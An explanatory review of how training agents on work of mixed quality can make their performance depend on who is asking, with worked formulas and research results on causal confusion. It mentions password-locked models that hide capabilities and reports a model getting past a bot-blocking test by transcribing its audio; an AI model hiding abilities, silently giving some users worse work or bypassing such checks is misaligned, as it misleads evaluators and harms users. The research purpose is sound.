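# How training on work of mixed quality can make an AI model's ability depend on who is asking

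## What it means for a model's ability to depend on who is asking

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. Developers often train agents to copy recorded work by people and other models, and the quality of that work varies. If the records show who asked for the work, a model can learn a connection between who asked and how well the work was done. It may then do the same task well for some people and badly for others, without anyone intending it.

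Suppose a software firm has two large customers, Northgate and Farrow. Northgate pays for a premium contract, so senior engineers handle nearly all of its support tickets, while trainees handle nearly all of Farrow's. The seniors usually reproduce a bug before they change the code and run the tests afterwards. The trainees often just patch the line named in the error message and close the ticket. After three years the firm trains a coding agent on its logs. Both customers then report the same bug in the same code. On Northgate's ticket the agent reproduces the bug, fixes it and runs the tests. On Farrow's it patches the line named in the error message, and the bug returns a week later. The agent treats the tickets differently because the customer's name was a good predictor of who had done the work in the logs, even though it has no bearing on how to fix the bug.

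### The basic terms

Each logged ticket is a **trace**, the recorded sequence of observations, actions and results from one attempt at a task. Researchers usually call it a trajectory. *JudgeMix* (2026), a paper on building training data for agents, writes it as τ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ), where q is the request, each a is an action and each o is what the environment returned, such as the output of a command. A checker then scores the whole attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The **demonstrator** is the person or model whose actions the trace records, here an engineer or a trainee. The **requester** is the person or organisation the work is for, here Northgate or Farrow.

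**Imitation learning** means training a model to predict, and so reproduce, the demonstrator's next action. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) lays out each trace for its research agent as a conversation, in which tool outputs take the place of the user's messages and the model learns to produce the next piece of reasoning and the next tool call. Many developers score the model only on the demonstrator's part. As *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the request and the tool outputs stay in view, but the model is not scored on predicting them. In its coding traces, which came from real users' tasks and averaged 52 tool calls each, the model was scored on under a quarter of the text. So the agent in the example may never learn to write the word "Farrow", but the word can still influence its action because the agent reads it before predicting that action.

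An **identity cue** is anything in the input that hints at who the requester or demonstrator is but has no bearing on the right answer. A customer's name is one, and an email domain, a contract tier or a spelling habit can be too. If Farrow runs an old version of a database, that fact is not an identity cue, because a good engineer would want to know it and an agent should take it into account.

Removing names does not remove every cue. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a Paris company that licenses corporate emails, chats and project files and turns them into training environments for AI labs. Its software replaces each person's name with the same substitute in every tool, so that a decision can be traced from an email thread to a project ticket. A model in training could associate "Person 12" with poor work as easily as it could a real name.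 A live request would not contain the substitute, so the association would matter in use only if another cue about the person, perhaps a job title or writing style, appeared in both the training data and the request. Peng and colleagues also use consistent substitutes, but they generate them at random and promise consistency only within a single trace. They discard any trace that contains a prominent company identifier.

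### Why the records are of mixed quality

*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the usual way to train agents as having a student imitate what a strong teacher does. Often there are several teachers. *SearchArt* (2026), which presents a method for training web-search agents, drew traces from at least three Qwen models and kept only attempts whose final answer another model judged correct. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used four teachers whose scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, ranged from 39.3% to 69.4%.

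A weaker model can be a better one to learn from. Yang and colleagues trained the same student model on 8,100 successful traces from each teacher, all on the same tasks. The student that copied the top-scoring teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 15.5% on the test, while the student that copied the lowest-scoring one, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 20.6%. They favour the explanation that DeepSeek more often inspected files before changing them and checked the result afterwards, which gave the student a procedure to copy. Quality therefore depends on the recorded work, and the rank of whoever did it is only a rough guide.

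A single demonstrator's work can also vary in quality. *MiroThinker* reports that raw traces from strong models often contained repetition, malformed tool calls and failures to retry after an error. Developers don't always want to discard failed attempts, however. For *Motif 3* (2026), developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions in failed traces where things tended to go wrong. They then obtained corrected actions for similar situations and trained on those alongside complete traces. Yang and colleagues trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek traces without correcting them. Their larger student model scored 16.1%, slightly better than when it was trained on Claude's successful traces, but their smaller one scored only 3.5%.

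Human work also varies in quality. Contractors paid to record demonstrations differ in skill and care, and old company logs contain whatever the staff did. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that Google bought Spirit Airlines' work records, including millions of emails, for $10 million after the airline collapsed. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, sells their Slack archives, emails and code. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure made nearly 100 deals in a year, and asks whether a failed company's habits are the best preparation for an AI meant to succeed in business.

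Company logs deserve the most attention here, whatever their average quality, because they record ordinary service, including the firm's decisions about which workers helped which requesters. When a lab has teacher models solve invented tasks, there may be no real requester, or the lab can pair requesters and teachers at random. Company logs also rarely include a grade for each worker. In contrast, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) studied imitation learning with simulated robots and set the demonstrators' expertise directly, at levels spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 in the main test.

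### Who did the work, who is asking and what role the model plays

The demonstrator is present only in the training data, though the model keeps what it absorbed from many demonstrators. A requester appears in both the training traces and the live conversation, so information about requesters can carry over from training to use. The role is an instruction from the developer or the user about how the model should behave, such as "You are a senior engineer".

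A role instruction can legitimately change the quality of the work, because it points the model towards a kind of demonstrator. "This ticket is from Farrow" describes the requester, so it should not affect the quality of the fix. In ordinary text, it can be unclear which of the two a statement describes. "I'm new to programming" describes the requester in a help-desk ticket, but at the top of a beginner's own blog post it describes the person whose code comes next. A model trained on both kinds of text has to infer which meaning applies. Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by adding a **source label**, a marker in the training data that identifies which demonstrator, or which class of demonstrator, produced a trace.

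Without such labels, a model can learn to use the requester's identity to predict the demonstrator. Suppose that seniors handle 90% of Northgate's tickets and 10% of Farrow's, and trainees handle the rest. Suppose also that seniors fix 90% of the bugs they see and trainees 50%, and that both customers send in the same mix of bugs. In the logs, Northgate's bugs are fixed 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) and Farrow's 54% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5). An agent that accurately reproduced the logs for each customer would reproduce that 32-point difference. If the firm had assigned tickets by coin toss, both figures would be 70%, and the customer's name would not help predict whether a bug was fixed. The difference therefore arises only if demonstrators differ in the quality of their work and the firm assigns them unevenly across customers.

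Businesses often give some customers better work than others, and this can happen without any ill will. A company might answer free users with a cheaper model and paying users with a better one, and later train a new model on both sets of conversations. A help desk might put its newest staff on the night shift, which happens to serve customers on another continent.

### Having an ability and showing it

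The agent in the example can fix Farrow's bug, since it fixed the same one for Northgate. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply what the model lacks. For a test of translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Swapping "Farrow" for "Northgate" gives the agent no information about debugging, so an agent that succeeds after the swap already possessed the ability.

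Greenblatt and colleagues say a capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt brings it out. As an extreme case, they deliberately built models that work well only when the prompt contains a password. **Elicitation** is the attempt, by prompting or further training, to make a model show an ability it has but does not display. A tester who always writes to the ticket agent as Northgate will overrate the service that Farrow gets, while one who always writes as Farrow will underrate what the agent can do. Underrating an ability is a safety problem if the ability is dangerous.

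A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to who is asking, such as its harness, the software that gives it tools and returns its errors, so a comparison between requesters has to hold the harness fixed. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in several harnesses. On one set of 63 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. In another task, Kimi K3 issued an image-editing command that hung. One harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and the model found the mistake and finished the job. PI set no limit on the command, so the run hung until its 40-minute deadline. The paper counted only one run per task, so some of the differences in score may be luck, but the hung command shows that a failed trace can come from a demonstrator that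 was able to do the work.

### What counts as a gap

A **group gap** is the difference in success rate between groups of requesters on the same tasks. If the agent fixes 43 of 50 bugs for Northgate and 27 of the same 50 for Farrow, the gap is 32 points. The tasks must be the same because a firm may well send its senior staff the hardest tickets, so a customer with hard problems can have a low success rate despite excellent service.

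A difference in tone or detail is not by itself a difference in ability. An agent might explain a patch to a beginner in six plain sentences and to an engineer in one, and if both patches work, both requesters have been well served. But if the short version leaves out a warning that the patch will delete a table, the engineer has received a worse answer. The success check can also reward the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues describe a task on which GPT-6 Astra met a test meant to keep out bots. In two harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete the test, which many companies would prefer, and scored 0. In another, after automatic prompts to continue, it got past the test by transcribing the audio version and scored 1.

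Openly announced access limits are also a separate matter. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company kept this arrangement for the next version, Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted users, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). People can object to these policies because they know about them, whereas Farrow gets a patch that looks finished and has no reason to suspect that another customer would have got a better one.

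### What each kind of evidence can show

Given assumptions like the percentages above, theory can show what a model would do if it copied its records perfectly, but not whether any real company's logs fit those assumptions or how close real training comes to perfect copying.

Controlled training is better evidence about causes, because the researchers decide who produced each trace and what marks it carries. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) trained models on routes through a grid by a simulated expert and a simulated novice, and compared data with and without source labels. If otherwise matching data sets give different results, the labels are the likely reason. But the grid was only 20 cells by 20, and the paper leaves natural-language data to future work. The labels also identified who produced each route,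 and the experiment included no one requesting a route, so extending the result to who is asking requires a separate argument or experiment.

Researchers can find unintended gaps in a deployed model's ability by changing the description of the user and comparing the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Such a result is direct evidence that a model treats people differently, but it is little evidence of why. Outsiders seldom see the training records, so they usually cannot check whether less educated people got worse help in those records or the gap arose at some other stage of training.

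## Theory: why a good imitator uses the identity cue

Imitation learning can produce a group gap even when training goes as intended. A model scores best when its probabilities match the records, and the customer's name helps it match the ticket logs. A short derivation gives the size of the gap and what it depends on.

### The mixture formula

Let x be the task, c the identity cue, a the action and z the type of demonstrator, here either expert or novice. P(a | x, c) is the share of recorded attempts with that task and cue in which the demonstrator took action a. The model assigns its own probabilities, q(a | x, c), and its loss on each attempt is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. The average over the data is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when q equals P, so a flexible enough model with enough data ends up matching P.

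Experts and novices both contributed to the records, so P is a weighted average of the two:

P(a | x, c) = Σ_z P(z | x, c) × p_z(a | x)

The sum Σ_z is over the types of demonstrator. The first factor is type z's share of the work done on this task for this requester. The second is the chance that someone of type z takes action a on this task. The formula assumes that each type works equally well for every requester, so the cue appears only in the first factor. If seniors also tried harder for Northgate, the gap would be wider.

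*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the simplest version, in which a random draw decides who handles each task. The weights are then equal, whatever the input. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary with the input. A customer's name is part of the input, so it can change the weights.

The 32-point difference in the ticket example follows from this formula. For a second case, suppose that experts succeed on 90% of tasks and novices on 40%. Experts produced 80% of the traces for group A and 20% of those for group B. A model that matches the records then succeeds at these rates:

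Group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Group B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a general rule:

group gap = (difference in expert share) × (difference in skill) = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.30

Over a set of tasks, the gap is the average of this product. It comes from the tasks on which experts and novices perform differently. Tasks that everyone or no one can do add nothing to it, so a test made up of easy tasks could miss it entirely.

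*Imitating the Imperfect* gives each demonstrator a number α between 0 and 1, the probability that any one of their recorded steps came from the best possible way of acting. This fits real demonstrators better than sorting them into two types, because the same engineer can be excellent at one step and careless at the next. The gap between the groups in their share of good steps is then the difference between their average α.

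Using the cue reduces the loss by a small but consistent amount. If the two groups are equally common and we look only at whether each attempt succeeded, a predictor that ignores the cue puts success at 65% for everyone, and its average loss is 0.93 bits per task. Using the cue lowers the loss to 0.86 bits, or by about 8%. In a real trace, which can run to thousands of words, the saving would be a far smaller part of the total loss. A model with little data might never learn to use the cue, but nothing in the loss penalizes using it.

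Imitation is also useful largely because a model can weight demonstrators by context. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two sources can outperform both only if a certain average is positive. It is again the average of a product, the difference in skill between the sources times the difference in how often each one handles the input. Lawyers comment on legal questions more often than cryptographers do and are better at them, so a model improves if it gives lawyers more weight on those questions. A model that can learn to associate legal questions with lawyers can learn to associate Farrow with trainees in the same way, because both are features of the input that predict who did the work.

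### Why the cue predicts the work but has no bearing on the task

Two different questions separate the lawyer case from the Farrow case. One is whether the cue helps to predict the action once the task is known. In the logs it does, for legal questions and for customer names alike. The other is whether the cue helps to predict if an action will work, once both the task and the action are known. For a customer's name the answer is no:

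P(success | x, a, c) = P(success | x, a)

A patch that fixes the bug at Northgate fixes the same bug at Farrow, but whether a question concerns law affects which answers are right. The imitation loss depends only on how well the model predicts the action, so it can't distinguish a cue that affects which actions work from one that doesn't.

The model is right about who did Farrow's work in the past. But once the agent takes over, the firm no longer assigns people to tickets and the same model handles them all, so a prediction of who would have done the work is no guide to how to do it. Imitation researchers call an imitator's reliance on such an input **causal confusion**.

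The developers of Maia-2, a chess model, produced this behaviour on purpose. The model predicts the move a human player would make, given the position and the player's rating, though the rating has no effect on which move is best. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which the model blunders when given the lowest rating and finds the best move when given a high one. On these positions, it chose the best move 14% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Because they picked positions where the rating changed the move, these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect usually is.

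The model still had its chess knowledge when it made poor moves. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. This fits the mixture formula, in which a model that serves both groups has to be able to produce both expert and novice work, and the cue only changes the balance between them.

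The balance can also carry over to new kinds of task. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained a small model on arithmetic equations that each began with a token naming the author. Some authors nearly always used the correct meaning of each operator, and others nearly always used a false one. When the training data lacked an author's work with one operator, the model favoured the correct answer for a reliable author and the false answer for an unreliable one. The pattern broke down when each of the main authors was reliable on a different set of operators. So if Farrow's trainees are worse than the seniors at everything, an agent might also write Farrow a worse report, even if the logs contain no reports. However, the tokens in this experiment named whoever did the work, and a requester's name is a less direct clue to its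 quality.

### What happens when the model picks the likeliest answer

The calculations so far assume that the model samples, choosing each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. Developers often lower the temperature setting, which shifts the model's choices towards the most likely answers. At a temperature of zero, it always gives the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that samples can't do better on average than its best demonstrator. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, and it let a chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 play at around 1500.

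The gap can disappear if the model always gives the likeliest answer, which acts as a vote among its sources. Suppose the novices' mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers, and the experts' mistakes are too. In group B the right answer has a probability of 50% and each wrong answer has about 8%, so the model gives both groups the right answer every time. Abreu and colleagues simulated 100 sources, each of which was right about only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent random errors on the rest. The model they trained on this material answered over 80% of questions correctly when it picked the likeliest answer, but close to 20% when it sampled.

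The same vote can make the gap between the groups total if people share a mistake. Suppose novices succeed 30% of the time, and everyone who fails, expert or novice, gives the same wrong answer. In group B, the right answer has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%, and the wrong one has 58%. In group A, the right answer has 78%. A model that always picks the most likely answer is therefore right every time for group A and wrong every time for group B. With these skill levels, the model picks the wrong answer whenever experts make up less than a third of the group.

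| Novices' work | How the model answers | Group A succeeds | Group B succeeds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% right, scattered mistakes | Samples | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 40% right, scattered mistakes | Picks the likeliest | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 30% right, one shared mistake | Samples | 78% | 42% | 36 |
| 30% right, one shared mistake | Temperature of 0.5 | 93% | 34% | 58 |
| 30% right, one shared mistake | Picks the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 100 |

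Shared mistakes are probably common. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, and the trainees in the ticket example share a habit of patching the line named in the error message. An agent that always took the most likely action could make the same mistake on every Farrow ticket of that kind.

Voting is more complicated on real work, because a bug may have several good fixes and one obvious wrong one. If group A's 78% divides equally among four correct patches, each gets 19.5%, and the shared mistake wins with 22%. Both groups would then get the bad patch, so there would be no gap between them, but the agent would be useless on that task.

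### Tasks with many steps

Small differences in care add up over a long task. If a worker gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, the chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this rule to work out how long a task a model can manage. An expert who errs on 1% of steps completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, and a novice who errs on 5% completes it 36% of the time. A gap of four percentage points per step becomes a gap of 46 points over the whole task. With the expert shares used above, group A's recorded success rate would be 73% and group B's 45%.

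A long trace also supplies a second kind of evidence about the demonstrator, namely the work so far. Let h stand for everything in the trace before the current step. The weight on each type is then

P(z | x, c, h) ∝ P(z | x, c) × (probability that type z would have taken the actions in h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The cue sets the starting weights, and each action adjusts them. Suppose experts begin by reproducing the bug 90% of the time and novices 10% of the time. A trace for group B that begins this way raises the weight on "expert" from 20% to 69%. A second sign, equally telling and independent of the first, raises it to 95%. For group A, the same two signs take the weight from 80% to over 99%. With enough history, the cue hardly matters.

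Models can make this kind of inference without any label. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a classifier to infer the players' skill from a chess model's internal state. The classifier labelled 99.4% of 4,000 games that opened with random moves as low-skill. The model also played such games badly, and adding a "high skill" direction to its internal activity raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. Part of its weakness in these games therefore came from imitating low-skill players.

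In use, however, an agent usually writes its own history. It chooses the first step when the cue is still the main evidence, so it reproduces the bug on 74% of group A's tickets and 26% of group B's. Because later steps follow from the first, the cue still affects step ten through the history, even if the history has made the cue itself redundant by then.

### When a model's own actions become evidence

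An agent can draw false conclusions if it treats its own past actions as a demonstrator's. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with an example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

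In these records the expert opens box 1 half the time and always finds a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks box 1 with probability one half, treats that choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is still one half, because the model chose at random. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location determined which box the expert opened.

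Ortega and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for an action imposed from outside. Let θ be the location of the prize. If the expert opens box 1, then P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1. If the model opens it, the correct probability is P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½, the same as before the choice. They call it a self-delusion when the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

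The problem gets worse over repeated choices. A second example has five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and colleagues had a model imitate this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence about the arms, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they show. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

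*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to uncertainty about who is acting. In the training data, an agent's actions are evidence about which agent it is and how well it will act later. A model that produces the actions itself can therefore choose them as though a less competent agent will take the later ones. The calculation below applies the idea to errors in a work log. It comes from neither paper, and its error rates are invented.

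Suppose experts err on 1% of steps and novices on 5%. The cue points to group A, so the agent's starting weight on "novice" is 20%. Then the agent makes one error of its own. Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.010 / 0.018 ≈ 56%

After one error, the chance of an error on the next step rises from 1.8% to 3.2%. A correct step is only weak evidence of an expert, because novices also get most steps right, so it takes about 39 correct steps in a row to undo the effect of one error. For group B, the weight on "novice" rises from 80% to 95%, and the next step's error rate rises from 4.2% to 4.8%. One error therefore raises the error rate more for the group that started with the lower rate, which narrows the gap between the two groups.

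The inference is false, since no novice is present, but it doesn't always make the results worse than the records. If the experts and novices had the same information as the model, some of a perfect imitator's runs go well throughout and others go badly, in the same proportions as in the records. The results can be worse for two reasons. First, the agent may make errors that its demonstrators did not, perhaps because it is a smaller model, and each extra error makes its later work more like a novice's. Second, the experts may have known something that the trace omits. A senior engineer who remembers last month's phone call can skip a check that an agent copying her needs to make. In that case, copying the expert could even be worse than copying a careful novice.

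Experiments on language models show that errors lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. They then edited the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of very large models too. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just the result of old errors being carried forward.

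Other evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one, while a larger model was 1.71 times as likely. The ratio rose partly because the larger model made fewer false claims after true ones. For code, *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that a model's continuation was 7 to 200 times as likely to contain a given type of error if the existing code already contained one.

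None of these results proves that the models were inferring a low-skilled author, because they may simply have repeated a pattern. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found signs of repetition in a puzzle whose solutions they could compare step by step. Models that had read a wrong solution produced new ones with a similar structure, even after being warned that the first was wrong. Expecting poor work in general would not explain why the new mistakes resembled the old ones so closely. Both processes could be happening, and either would make an agent's early errors likely to lead to more.

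### When no gap arises

The gap is a product, so it disappears if either factor is zero. The expert shares are equal, making one factor zero, if the cue carries no information about skill once the task is known. Suppose a firm sends every hard bug to its seniors and every easy one to its trainees, whoever the customer is, and Northgate reports more hard bugs. Northgate's name is associated with senior work in the logs overall, but not among tickets for the same bug. The name doesn't improve the predictions of a model that can judge difficulty from the ticket, but a model that judges difficulty badly may still use the name as a stand-in for it.

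The other factor is zero if the demonstrators differ in style but are equally good. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on solutions that followed two different search strategies, each labeled with its strategy. The model was right 98.5% of the time with the label and 97.9% without it. A customer's name would be just as harmless if it predicted only which of two equally good methods an engineer preferred.

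A gap also disappears from the remaining steps if the history already reveals how skilled the demonstrator is. As the earlier calculation shows, this protects the requester only if the history came from somewhere other than the agent's own cue-influenced choices, for example when an agent takes over a half-finished job from a careful engineer. A reliable source label, like those Yu and colleagues used, can remove the gap from the first step, because the requester's name then adds nothing to the prediction.

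The remaining case is a training objective that rewards success instead of resemblance to the records. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the bug is fixed, the best action for a given bug is the same for every customer, so the cue gives no advantage. A model that does worse work for Farrow loses reward on Farrow's tickets, but this corrects it only if those tickets appear in training. If all the practice tasks are anonymous, training may do little to change what the model does when it sees the name.

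Developers often combine the two objectives by starting from an imitator and penalising the model for moving too far from it. Under the usual form of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the imitator's odds of success by a fixed factor. If the factor is nine, group A's success rate rises from 80% to 97% and group B's from 50% to 90%. This leaves a gap of 7 percentage points, down from 30.

An imitator asked for successful work can behave differently from a model trained to succeed. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random and start with a diamond usually pick a heart later and lose, so only a third of the wins in random play start with a diamond.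 A model that learned from random players and is asked for a winning game therefore starts with a heart two times out of three.

Suppose, going beyond the paper, that experts always complete a diamond opening and novices play at random, while both choose their first card by coin toss. With the expert shares above, a model that has to produce a win would open with a diamond 63% of the time for group A and 44% of the time for group B. It would win 81% of its games for group A and 72% for group B, although it could win every game for either group. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the problem in the limit. In this game, each round of retraining on winning games doubles the odds of a diamond opening for both groups.

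Some evidence suggests that training for success weakens the effect of past errors. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed equally accurate however many mistakes the record contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards completing the task, or that the result may have occurred because the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in view. The protection was incomplete on harder problems. When Cheng and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B one wrong solution to each of 132 difficult science questions and told it to check the solution first, its accuracy fell from 58% to 34%. GPT-5's accuracy changed much less, falling from 88% to 82% on one set of 13 competition problems and rising slightly on another set of 16.

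## Causal confusion: what imitation research says about misleading inputs

Researchers who train cars and robots by imitation have long known that an input can predict what the demonstrator does and still mislead the imitator. Their standard example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A customer's name on a support ticket also misleads an imitator, but for a different reason, and several methods that fix the brake-light problem do little to fix this one.

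### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only model B drives well on the road. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking the next, so model A has learned to brake when the light is on. Once model A is driving, the light comes on only if it has already braked, so it may never start braking for a pedestrian.

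An extra input usually does little harm to a predictor, because a coincidence in the training data tends to hold in the test data too. In imitation, the coincidence can stop holding as soon as the model takes over, because the model's own actions then determine what it sees next. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because the human was driving in those too.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. One imitator could see the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen, and the other couldn't. Both predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. When they had to act, the imitator that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it played worse than the other imitator even though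 it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on recorded driving than one without it (0.83 against 0.99). But when it drove, it went only about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

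### Finding the inputs that matter

The solution is to find out which inputs the expert uses and hide the rest. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ possible subsets, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any subset by hiding inputs at random during training. To choose among the subsets, they either let the network act with different ones and compared the total reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. When they asked the expert, they favoured the subsets that best predicted the answers. A simple linear model estimated how much each input helped, so they didn't have to try every subset.

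Comparing rewards worked better. It found the right inputs in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a similar imitator that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert also found the right inputs in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) in which an expert labels the situations the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of labels for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for a good score.

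Relying on the recordings alone would have given the wrong answer about which inputs influenced the expert. In MountainCar, the misleading input carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's choice, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Given what had happened a moment earlier, none of the three added more than 0.03 bits, so a standard algorithm for inferring causes from data would have ruled out all of them.

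Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute this explanation. In these experiments the imitator sees everything that influences the expert, so there is no hidden cause to confuse it. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain imitation would recover the expert's behaviour. They attribute the failures to feedback, in which a small error takes the imitator into situations that the recordings barely cover, where it makes more errors. In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the task's length. On this account, enough varied data would fix the brake light problem, but it would not help Farrow, because an agent with unlimited logs would only learn Farrow's 54% success rate more exactly.

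### When the expert knows something the imitator doesn't

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem, in which the recordings omit something that influenced the expert. In its example, a driver who has heard the weather forecast slows down for ice that no camera can see. An imitator that tries to infer the missing fact from the trip so far may take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

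The solution is to infer the hidden fact only from how the environment responds. The imitator first explores the environment. It isn't given any information about whether there is ice, so its actions contain no clue about that. A second model learns to estimate the hidden fact from what happens after each action. The researchers then run this second model on the expert's recordings and train the imitator to copy the expert given the estimate.

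In one test, the controls for a lunar lander's left and right engines could be swapped, and only the expert was told whether they were. On this and two other tasks, plain imitation did much worse than an imitator that was given the hidden fact. The new method matched DAgger on two of the three tasks and came close on the third. However, it needs access to the environment and assumes the hidden fact stays the same throughout an attempt.

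Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, add disturbances that even the expert doesn't see. They use airline pricing as an example. The pricing staff know about seasons and special events, which the data omit. Operating costs also move the recorded prices, but the staff don't know these costs when they set their profit margins. The recorded action at time t is then

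aₜ = π(sₜ, vₜ) + eₜ

where π is the expert's policy, s is the recorded situation, v is what only the expert knows and e is the disturbance. A good imitator should infer v and ignore e. Plain imitation picks up both, because the disturbance leaves marks on the recent history as well as on the action.

Their method assumes that each disturbance stops mattering within k steps. History from more than k steps ago is therefore unrelated to the current disturbance, but it still contains information about the season. The method uses this older history to generate a plausible recent history, and fits the policy to the generated version. In a simulated pricing task, it came closest to the expert, while plain imitation did about as badly as acting at random. When disturbances lasted 20 steps, the method did little better than one that ignored the season. It also requires k, or an upper limit on it,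 which generally can't be confirmed from the data.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) applies the same framework to the brake light. The hazard on the road is the disturbance, since it both makes the driver brake and turns on the light.

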